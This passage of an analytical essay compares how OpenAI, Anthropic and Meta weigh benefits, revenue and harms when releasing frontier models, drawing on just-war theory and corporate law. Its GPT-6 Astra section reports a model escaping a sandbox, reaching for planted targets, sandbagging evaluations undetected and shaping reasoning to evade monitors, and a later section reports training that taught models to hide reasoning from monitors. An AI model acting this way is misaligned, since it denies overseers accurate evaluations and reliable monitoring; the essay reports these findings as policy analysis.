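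This clause loosens the threshold without counting benefits. OpenAI would have to show that the world is already about as dangerous without the release, but not that anyone gains from it. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of a careless rival. OpenAI could meet it with safeguards only slightly better than the rival's, as long as overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

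Anthropic's commitments apply to models that could fully replace its research staff at competitive cost or that are part of a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

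Whether Anthropic may release a model could therefore depend on its rivals. Suppose the model's expected benefits are very large but the argument that its risks are contained is weak. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it has to wait, however large the benefits are, as it would under a threshold rule. If a careless rival is about to release something equivalent, Anthropic may go ahead, provided that the board and the trust approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Under the purpose-linked ledger, rivals' models could affect the decision only by changing the baseline, and so the size of H. They could not make an excluded benefit count.

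### Meta's two frameworks

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (2025) allowed benefits to change a release decision only when Meta already considered the catastrophic risk to be moderate. Meta would stop work on a critical-risk model if it could not mitigate the risk. Below that level, it would consider "both potential risks and benefits", but it promised not to release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

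Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, drops the sentence about weighing risks and benefits below the critical level. It also changes the thresholds. In 2025 a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. Now a model is High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. More models should meet this lower bar, but the prescribed measures sound milder. "Do not release" has become "deploy with mitigations", and "stop development" has become "develop with mitigations". The practical change for High models may be modest, since both versions require Meta to reduce the risk to the moderate level before release.

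Meta is more specific than OpenAI about what counts as enough protection. It gives an illustrative criterion for one test of whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. These figures measure how well the safeguards perform. Expected harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how much an unsafe answer would help them.

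Meta kept a passage on benefits almost word for word. The passage describes benefits to society as the reason for developing advanced AI and admits that they are hard to measure. Meta notes that even when revenue can be measured in dollars or productivity as a percentage, deciding how much these gains matter to society takes some subjective judgement. It does not specify whether the revenue is its own or its users'. Meta says that it considers both benefits and risks, and that considering benefits leads it towards mitigations that preserve them, but it offers no rule for combining the two.

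At the planning stage, Meta's staff record a model's intended uses and anticipated benefits, which help them identify comparable models. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk later decides whether to deploy the model, informed by an analysis of the residual risk. For models at the moderate risk level or below, Meta says the final decision may involve "additional factors" outside the framework. It doesn't list these factors, so they could include profit.

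### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Are benefits counted? | Which benefits | Which harms | Who decides | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | None | Severe harm in three areas | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Threshold |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | None | Systemic risks, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | As above, with a separate board overseeing EU risks | Threshold with a safety margin |
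| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes, in periodic reports | Benefits to the world | Catastrophic risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk is central | Symmetric for benefits, but not for harms |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes, below the critical level | Benefits to society, including economic ones | Catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological risks | A leadership team | Threshold, then an unspecified weighing |
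| Meta, 2026 | Discussed, but not in the thresholds | As in 2025 | As in 2025, plus loss of control | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Threshold, with other factors allowed below it |

No row matches the harm-weighted rule. OpenAI's safety margin comes closest to weighting harm, but OpenAI applies it to a ceiling and never uses it when balancing harms against benefits.

The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them and governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve would score 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, which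 is the T in a threshold rule. Anthropic and Meta rewrote their frameworks in 2026, after the study came out, so its scores do not apply to their current versions. The study assessed only risk management, so a company could score well while valuing benefits badly.

### GPT-6 Astra

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models such as Astra until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

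OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned training run was still on hold then, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

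OpenAI said these precautions brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitored. It did not publish a comparison of these burdens with the benefits of having Astra sooner.

OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. But OpenAI's two main statements on Astra's release, on 1 and 3 September, don't mention a new version. The company had specified tougher safeguards in a series of announcements, and it judged them sufficient under the existing test.

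On 1 September OpenAI set out the evidence for the Critical rating. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened web browser, escaped its protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The company then argued that its safeguards made release acceptable, partly because Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers set both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Astra never tried to reach those targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests.

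In the release statement two days later, however, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI replied that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely overall to break security restrictions. Both findings are relevant to H, but without a stated T, an outsider cannot tell how close Astra came to failing.

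None of the seven points in that statement weighs a benefit against a risk. OpenAI did cite benefits in deciding who could use which functions. It called helping defenders to find and fix vulnerabilities a "central pillar" of its safety approach. After the first small group of testers, it planned to open the advanced cyber functions to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It also warned that its safeguards would at first obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately intended.

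Treating defence as part of safety affects how its benefits are counted. Suppose that defenders using Astra prevent attacks that would have caused 30 units of harm. OpenAI could record those 30 units as a benefit or subtract them from H. Under a threshold rule, only the subtraction helps the case for release. The choice also matters if only purpose-linked benefits count and the release has some other purpose, such as tutoring. The 30 units would then be excluded as an incidental benefit but would count in full as a reduction in H. A developer that counts only purpose-linked benefits would therefore have to decide in advance whether H covers only the harms that a release causes or the net change in harm across the world. Otherwise it could count excluded benefits as avoided harms.

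In late September, OpenAI delayed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A threshold rule would require a delay whenever safeguards fell short, however useful the model was. Weighing benefits and harms symmetrically could also favor a delay if the expected harm was large enough or if a short delay would remove most of it.

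### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction but allowed it. On 2 April Anthropic had amended the policy to clarify that it might pause development or deployment even when its commitments about competitors did not apply.

Benefits played a larger part in Anthropic's stated reasons here than in OpenAI's for releasing Astra. The programme specifically aimed to secure important software, and Anthropic chose partners who could do that. Meanwhile, it gave up most of what a general release would have brought, such as discoveries in other fields and income from ordinary subscribers. This looks like the purpose-linked ledger in practice, except that the ledger restricts which benefits a developer may count when it decides, while Anthropic restricted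 what people could do with the model.

A developer could arrive at Project Glasswing by either route. The numbers below are invented, and cyber defence is assumed to be the purpose throughout.

| Option | P | I | C | H | Symmetric ledger | Purpose-linked ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release in April | 40 | 50 | 30 | 150 | −30 | −110 |
| Selected defenders only | 35 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
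| Full release with better guardrails | 40 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 60 | −20 |

In April, both ledgers come out against full release and in favour of the restricted programme, so the decision does not show which kind of reasoning was used. The third row represents a later general release, like that of Claude Fable 5 in June, with better guardrails that reduce H from 150 to 60. Full release now comes out ahead of the restricted programme on the symmetric ledger. The purpose-linked ledger still comes out against full release because it excludes the 80 units of incidental and commercial benefit.

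Anthropic's reported reason for the June release was that its new guardrails made a model of this class safe enough for general use, which is threshold reasoning. In April the company had cited both the model's danger and its value to defenders, but by June the question was mainly how much danger remained. A rule that counted only purpose-linked benefits would have required Anthropic to state the purpose of the general release. If that purpose was still cyber defence, the company would have had to show that opening the model to everyone added enough defensive value to outweigh all the added harm.

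### Whether any framework excludes commercial benefit

None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta frameworks expressly excludes commercial benefit. OpenAI leaves revenue off the Safety Advisory Group's list, but it also leaves off cures for diseases, and the list does not bind the executives who make the final decision. Anthropic's phrase "benefits to the world" is hard to square with counting profit for its own sake. The company also acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which suggests that it sees those priorities as a pressure to resist.

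Meta's framework comes closest to counting commercial benefits. It mentions revenue in its discussion of benefits. For a model at the critical level, it also promises controls to prevent theft or tampering, but only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The cost to Meta can therefore affect how much risk remains, even if nobody counts profit as a benefit.

Each company would have to make different changes to weigh only purpose-linked benefits against all foreseeable harms. OpenAI could keep its ceiling and add a second test requiring those benefits to exceed the harms. Anthropic would have to make its comparison before each release, count lesser harms and replace "benefits to the world" with a specific aim. Meta would have to say which additional factors its executives may consider. Each company would also need an aim narrow enough to exclude some benefits. Almost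 any benefit to a user would fall within Meta's stated vision, "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone".

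## Revenue, competitive position and prestige as benefits

An economist may count a company's profit as a gain to society simply because somebody receives it. Anthropic instead defends its commercial success by arguing that a careful developer has to stay among the leaders to do certain kinds of safety work and to influence governments and rivals. Staying there takes revenue. If Anthropic is right, excluding revenue from the benefits of a release could also exclude something that protects the public.

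### Anthropic's case in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current version of its policy, covers all the company's activities, including models it runs only internally. After estimating four kinds of catastrophic risk, Anthropic discusses the benefits it can provide as a successful frontier company. It counts only "differential impacts", meaning benefits beyond what the industry as a whole would bring. This standard is demanding because it excludes any discovery that a rival's model would have made just as soon.

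One claimed benefit is that Anthropic can steer its models towards especially useful work in fields such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It gives nonprofits a 70–75% discount on its team and enterprise plans. A dedicated team gives leading users in socially valuable fields about the same support as Anthropic's highest-revenue customers. Anthropic has also built tools that connect Claude to scientific literature, and more than 10,000 scientists had used them in the previous 28 days.

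Anthropic also tries to make safety practices cheap and workable enough for other developers to copy. It argues that a company competing at the frontier is best placed to do this, since anyone else would only be theorising about what such a company can afford. Its examples include Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles; Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models' behaviour; and Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

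The remaining benefit is information. Anthropic publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities and data on AI's economic effects, and it advises policymakers. It analysed the pros and cons of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and later supported SB 53, the state's transparency law. Anthropic believes working with some of the world's most capable models gives it credibility it would otherwise neither have nor deserve.

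Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment so far pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do such things. Elsewhere it considers what users would lose, as when it hesitates to extend its filters to every use that might help with novel biological weapons because broader filters could obstruct beneficial research. But the final determination depends mainly on the company's place at the frontier, which is a commercial benefit and so is excluded from the purpose-linked ledger.

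Anthropic does not quantify these benefits. It says they may become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise, so in February the conclusion rested largely on its judgement that the risks were low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one part of that judgement with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The risk may still have been very low, but the finding weakens the premise that allowed Anthropic to say so little about the size of the benefits.

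Anthropic also concedes that its success may do harm. It attracts investment to the whole industry by showing that advanced AI makes money, and it encourages suppliers to build more computing power by reserving capacity. A sale that pays for safety research can therefore also draw more money into AI development. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation) without adopting the same safeguards. Anthropic leaves open whether faster progress is bad overall. Faster progress leaves less time for research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

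### What changed in August

By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's production software. AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

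The list of benefits had changed too. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Anthropic Risk Report*, it included the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its work on the character and welfare of its models. The list still included beneficial deployments and published information.

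Some of these benefits are acts of restraint, so their value depends on what would have happened otherwise. Restricting a dangerous model is a benefit compared with a world in which someone else releases an equivalent model more freely. But if nobody else would have built one soon, Anthropic was containing a danger it had created itself.

Anthropic still concluded that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test. Because the estimated risk is higher, that conclusion has to depend more on the benefits. Anthropic had said in February that this might happen.

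### From a release to lower risk

The argument has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a release brings in revenue, revenue keeps the company at the frontier, its position there makes safety research and influence possible, and these reduce the risk from AI.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Release → revenue | The sales that the company would lose by restricting, delaying or withholding this model |
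| Revenue → frontier position | How far those sales change the company's chance of staying among the leaders, given its cash and its access to investors |
| Frontier position → safety research and influence | Work that would not happen, or would be clearly worse, without a developer at the frontier |
| Safety research and influence → lower risk | Changes in what rivals and governments do, and a fall in risk larger than any increase from faster progress |

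Selling access to frontier models brings in money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But most of a company's sales would continue for a while if it delayed its next model, so total revenue greatly overstates what a single release contributes.

The link from revenue to frontier position is harder to judge. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments needs rapid growth or very patient investors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Monthly revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion, roughly 4% of that sum, so Anthropic could afford to lose a month's sales. The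 larger danger of a delay is that customers and investors might move to a rival and not come back.

A company can also stay at the frontier without releasing its best model. Axios reports that Anthropic heavily uses Model 2 internally and has no plans to release it, though it is somewhat more capable than the models the company sells. Sales of earlier models can pay for this kind of work.

Some safety research needs a frontier developer. Outsiders can't inspect unreleased models unless the company lets them, and they can't directly see how millions of people use released ones. But Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers are looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any time. These researchers need somebody to build capable models and give them access, but they don't need to work for the developer.

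As evidence for the last link, Anthropic can point to other developers' use of its methods. It describes Constitutional AI as widely used and notes that researchers cited the paper more than 1,000 times in 2025. Citations and adoption are good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of lower risk, because a developer may use a safety method to make a more powerful model fit to sell.

Suppose the company reduces expected harm by S if it stays at the frontier. Let q₁ be the probability that it stays there if it releases a model now, q₀ the probability if it takes a safer option, and A the extra harm from speeding up the race. The net benefit of releasing now, through the company's position at the frontier, is (q₁ − q₀)S − A.

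Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 200 units and A is 1. If a three-month delay would lower the company's chance of staying at the frontier from 0.90 to 0.88, releasing now has a net benefit of 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 3 units. If the alternative is instead to stop developing frontier models altogether, the chance would fall from 0.90 to 0.10. Even if A rises to 40, continuing has a net benefit of 0.80 × 200 − 40 = 120 units.

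The argument is therefore much stronger against leaving the industry than against delaying or restricting a release. Anthropic's reports assess whether the company should continue at all, and revenue looks most valuable in that comparison. A developer deciding about one model would have to use the smaller figure, because crediting the full 120 units to every release would count the same benefit many times.

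### When a commercial gain becomes purpose-linked

A developer whose aim is as broad as benefiting humanity could call almost any revenue purpose-linked by promising to spend it well. Suppose instead that the developer aims to make advanced AI safer and wants to count some of its commercial gain towards that aim. Four tests could determine which gains belong in P and which stay in C.

Under Hurka's rule about means, a gain counts only if it contributes directly to the aim. The rule would exclude revenue, which is a by-product of selling the model, just as it excludes a wartime economic boom. But the part of a fee that keeps a defensive programme running, unlike any profit beyond that, resembles the cost savings that Hurka does count.

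The revenue must also make a counterfactual difference. If investors would have paid for the same safety work after a delay, the sales made in the meantime funded no extra work. Developers should compare the release with their best alternative, which will often be a restricted release.

The company must also make a binding commitment about how it will use the money, because revenue can pay for anything. A company that earns an extra $1 billion could spend it on safety research, on training a more dangerous model or on dividends. A contract or a clause in its charter could commit the money to safety research in advance, but this would achieve nothing if the company cut its existing safety budget by the same amount. Hurka is less strict about war, since he counts distant goods even when they depend on other people's later decisions. The stricter test seems fair here because the company that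 profits from the release also decides how to spend the money.

The last test is that the developer has no safer way to get the same good, such as raising money from donors or investors, or selling an older model. This test resembles the last-resort condition in just war theory. It stops a developer from citing its safety research to justify a danger it could have avoided.

### Three of Anthropic's examples

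The discount for nonprofits does little to make revenue purpose-linked. A charity that gets Claude cheaply may do more good, but that good benefits the charity and the people it helps, and would count as P or I depending on the aim. The commercial gain comes from other customers, whose payments make the discount affordable. Anthropic could withdraw the discount or offer the same charities an older, safer model. Many of them could also use a rival's product, so the difference to them may be only a lower price or somewhat better answers.

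Constitutional Classifiers come much closer to passing. People constantly try to get around a widely used model's filters, and the developer learns from their attempts, so deployment leads fairly directly to better safeguards. Publication also secures the benefit more firmly than a promise would, because Anthropic can't take back a method that others have already learned. But a published method will go on helping whether or not Anthropic releases another model, so only the further improvement expected from the new release can count in that release's favour. Anthropic would also have to show that it couldn't learn as much from a restricted release or from paying testers to attack the filters.

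Support for SB 53 is a less direct benefit, because revenue and frontier models would have to give Anthropic influence, the influence would have to help the law pass, and the law would have to make AI safer. Other people supported the law too, so it is hard to tell how much difference Anthropic made. Money can affect politics more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic donated money to promote policies that would keep meaningful safeguards and require transparency from AI companies. Once the company has paid, the commitment is binding. But the donation also promoted American leadership in AI, which suits an American AI company, and a charitable foundation could have given the money without releasing a model.

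### Prestige

Prestige matters to this argument mainly as a source of influence. Public excitement about a launch doesn't improve safety by itself, but officials may listen more closely to a company that has built one of the best models. Anthropic's word "credibility" covers both expertise and status. A developer that has tested a dangerous model has expertise because it knows facts that officials need. Status would make people listen even if the company had nothing useful to tell them.

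Expertise could pass the four tests if officials changed a policy because of evidence that only the developer could supply. The case for counting status is much weaker, because one company usually gains it at another's expense, so the gains and losses largely cancel out across society. The company that loses status may also respond by moving faster. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead has pushed OpenAI in particular to work harder on capabilities.

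### Doubts about the company's own verdict

Mowshowitz's main objection to the August conclusion is that Anthropic is judging itself ("They would think that"). He can see both sides, and says a lot depends on how the company acts in future, because the purpose of reaching the frontier was to be able to act well later. An outsider can't verify that kind of benefit when the company releases a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not. METR's criticism in February shows that such a review can find weaknesses.

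In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that the process that rewards its models during training had sometimes had access to their written reasoning. This can teach a model to hide its thinking from the people and programs that monitor it. The problem affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believed it had substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing this. The mistake weakens Anthropic's claim to have worked out good safety practices for others to copy, although disclosing it supports the company's claim that it informs the world.

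The argument also suits Anthropic's financial interests, which makes some critics suspicious. A RealClearMarkets opinion piece, *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026), questions whether the safest company must lead the race and points out that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion from investors. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes pressure for profit across AI companies. These companies depend on scarce employees who own shares and on large technology firms for resources, so the pressure can come from inside the company as well as from ordinary shareholders.

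In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. If many of them did, the link between frontier position and safety research would weaken, because a company can't do good safety research without people who care about it. Their departure would also allow a rapid public test of the companies' claims. If outside groups could then do most of the same work, much less of S would depend on any company staying at the frontier.

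The companies reply that withdrawing would let less careful developers take the lead. In its policy, Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing while others continue. This argument holds only if the company is more careful than whoever would replace it and the race would continue at about the same speed without it. Anthropic can't be confident about the speed, because it has admitted that its own success may accelerate the industry. Any company that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, but at most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

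The case for staying at the frontier is strongest when rivals won't slow down whatever the company does. A coordinated slowdown would remove much of that case, because a careful developer could then wait without losing its place. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing, the company commits to accepting evaluators inside its offices but makes its other proposals for slowing development conditional on the whole industry joining in. He also reports that Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over much of the work of improving AI. Automated research is one of the four catastrophic risks that Anthropic assesses, so its effort to stay at the frontier could increase a risk that its position there is supposed to help reduce.

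### How company law treats profit

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public benefit as well as profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's specific public purpose. That purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

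This duty is broader than the comparison in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the people materially affected by a release could include victims of fraud as well as victims of a catastrophe. But it also counts profit as a benefit, which makes it closer to a symmetric ledger than to the purpose-linked one. The duty has no fixed weights, and The Fletcher School notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the different interests and which benefits and harms to report.

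The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's legal form allows directors to pursue both profit and the public mission. That form makes directors accountable only to stockholders, which Anthropic did not think was enough, so it created the trust and gave it the power to elect a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, but others can overrule them. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving the founders and employees together the power to do so.

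Selling shares to the public gives a company another way to count harms, by their effect on investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives little space to risks for everyone else. The imbalance isn't surprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But harm to other people can appear there mainly as a threat to the share price, through lawsuits or new regulation, and then it counts only as far as it costs the company money.

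### OpenAI's mission-only term

OpenAI accepted a much stricter duty when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The campaign Not For Private Gain had objected to an earlier plan because directors of such a corporation have no overriding duty to its mission unless the certificate of incorporation creates one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the reorganisation, demanded changes. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted to keep the company's financial interests from diluting its public safety mission.

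Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the corporation's board must "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". It may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The memorandum places this duty in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain confirms that the certificate contains it.

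The same memorandum gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it can refuse a model that passes the test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the term would have barred directors from weighing shareholders' lost profits against the safety reasons for the delay.

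This is a real legal duty that excludes profit, and it comes close to the purpose-linked ledger. The main difference is that its purpose is broader. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the duty removes shareholders' gains from C but moves most of I into P.

Directors might also be able to count some commercial benefits because they serve the mission. The term bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it leaves open whether they may consider revenue as a means of paying for safety research. The nonprofit is also a large stockholder, with a stake that Not For Private Gain (2026) values at close to $200 billion, so a higher share price gives it more to spend on the mission. If directors could count that, the ban would exclude very little. The four tests would help here because the nonprofit's ownership commits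 part of the gain to it but doesn't show that a riskier release was the only way to obtain that gain.

The scope of the term is also uncertain. The memorandum expressly covers decisions by the committee and by the board on the same matters, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue. It could treat a whole release decision as one, or it could apply the mission-only duty just to the choice of safeguards and treat the launch date as an ordinary business matter, in which case shareholders' interests would again count in setting that date.

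Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had formally asked for two model delays and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found few details of these cases and no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Almost every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the corporation's board, so they had to consider profit in one discussion and ignore it in another.

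OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public could lead it to seek changes to the term. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement so that it could get a reasonable valuation. Ending the memorandum with California requires the written consent of both parties.

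## Which harms count against a release

Excluding profit settles which benefits count, but a developer also has to decide which harms it should answer for. The proposed rule counts all foreseeable harms. Taken literally, that is a very long list, which would include a terrorist starting a pandemic with a model's help, a pensioner losing money to a scam, and a rival company cutting its own testing short.

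### Catastrophes and everyday harms

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how many kinds of AI harm OpenAI's framework covers. They matched the risks that OpenAI prioritises for evaluation to the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks drawn from the literature.

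The framework's three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) fall within three of the 24 categories. OpenAI plans some research, but no systematic evaluation, in three more. The other 18 include privacy, false information, fraud, overreliance on AI, and declining job quality. Even within the category for weapons and cyberattacks, the framework doesn't require tests of whether a model helps people build lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

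The count may exaggerate the gap, because three categories could contain most of the expected harm. OpenAI also runs tests outside the framework, such as its evaluations of o3 and o4-mini for hallucinations, fairness and disallowed content. But the framework gives no guidance on safeguards for risks outside its priorities, so a bad result on those tests would not trigger any set response.

Coggins and colleagues also graded whether each clause of the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They found that OpenAI requests evaluation of a few risks and demands evaluation of none, partly because the chief executive can bypass the process. They also point out that the framework is only a PDF file. No voluntary policy could pass that test, so this finding reveals less about OpenAI than the finding about scope does.

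OpenAI prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria tend to exclude slow harms and harms that are hard to measure. Coggins and colleagues object that such harms can still be severe.

Anthropic argues in its February 2026 report that it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading its staff across many. It looks for risks where the expected damage is high and AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies. Other teams at the company study self-harm, child safety and effects on jobs. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report still did not include cyberattacks among its main threats. He thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice, even if they are not catastrophic enough on their own to qualify.

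Anthropic's argument is good for deciding where to build safeguards, but it doesn't show which harms to weigh. A million extra frauds costing $500 each would do more expected damage than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster.

Some everyday harms are also fatal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about how severe AI harms are likely to be. One gave zero probability to AI causing only minor harm, because there were already documented cases of AI-assisted suicide.

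### Harm through other people's choices

Much of the harm from a release happens only because somebody misuses the model, which raises the question of how much that harm should count against the release. Hurka leaves the same question open for war, but he sets out a range of answers.

On one extreme view, another person's wrong choice removes all responsibility from whoever made it possible. Hurka rejects this view because it would mean that the just side is never responsible for any of a war's harms, since the enemy's resistance to a just war is always wrong. On this view, NATO could have defended Czechoslovakia in 1968 and blamed the resulting nuclear war entirely on the Soviet Union. An AI developer that took this view could ignore every crime its users committed.

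The opposite extreme counts all resulting harm in full. Hurka thinks this may be correct, but he finds it questionable for suicide bombers and people who volunteer as human shields, because it would give their deaths as much weight as anyone else's.

One intermediate view discounts harm only when the victim makes the wrongful choice. A broader version also discounts harm when someone's choice merely worsens a harmful process already under way. After the 1991 bombing of Iraq, for instance, civilians died because water filtration plants had been damaged, and the Iraqi government could have prevented some of those deaths by repairing the plants faster.

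Suppose an adult deliberately gets around a released model's safety filter and hurts himself. Suppose also that a gang uses the model to attack a hospital, and the damage is worse because the hospital's managers neglected its backups. The narrower version discounts only the adult's harm to himself. The broader version also discounts the extra damage caused by the neglected backups. Neither discounts the attack itself, because the gang starts a new harmful process and the victims did not choose that process.

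McMahan prefers a partial discount for any harm that an act provokes others to commit. In his example, a country fighting a just war knows that if it continues, its enemy will destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon. He thinks this must bear on whether the country may fight on, but he doubts that the deaths should count as much as if a natural force had caused them, since it usually matters who does the killing. He does not say how large the discount should be.

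How much a developer discounts harm from misuse can decide whether a release passes. If a release has 50 units of purpose-linked benefit, 10 units of accidental harm and 80 units of harm from misuse, it fails by 40 when misuse counts in full but passes if the developer discounts misuse by more than half.

This discount is separate from the probability of misuse, which the formula for expected harm already includes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make a weapon much worse than Covid-19, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, mostly on purpose. Multiplied together, these give a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 that a given group makes such a weapon and it is used within a decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low.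 They already allow for the possibility that nobody will choose to make or use the weapon, so a further discount would have to rest on the claim that the developer is less to blame.

The common law of negligence gives developers little support for that claim. Another person's later act can break the chain of causation between careless conduct and damage, but usually not when the risk of that act is what made the conduct careless. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped from officers who should have been supervising them, took boats and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, even though the offenders had chosen to take the boats. A developer that tests a model for its usefulness in cyberattacks would struggle to argue later that it had not foreseen such an attack.

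The law of war contains a similar idea. As Hurka notes, Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations. Some just war theorists disagree. Paul Ramsey, for example, blamed the Viet Cong for civilian deaths because its fighters hid among villagers.

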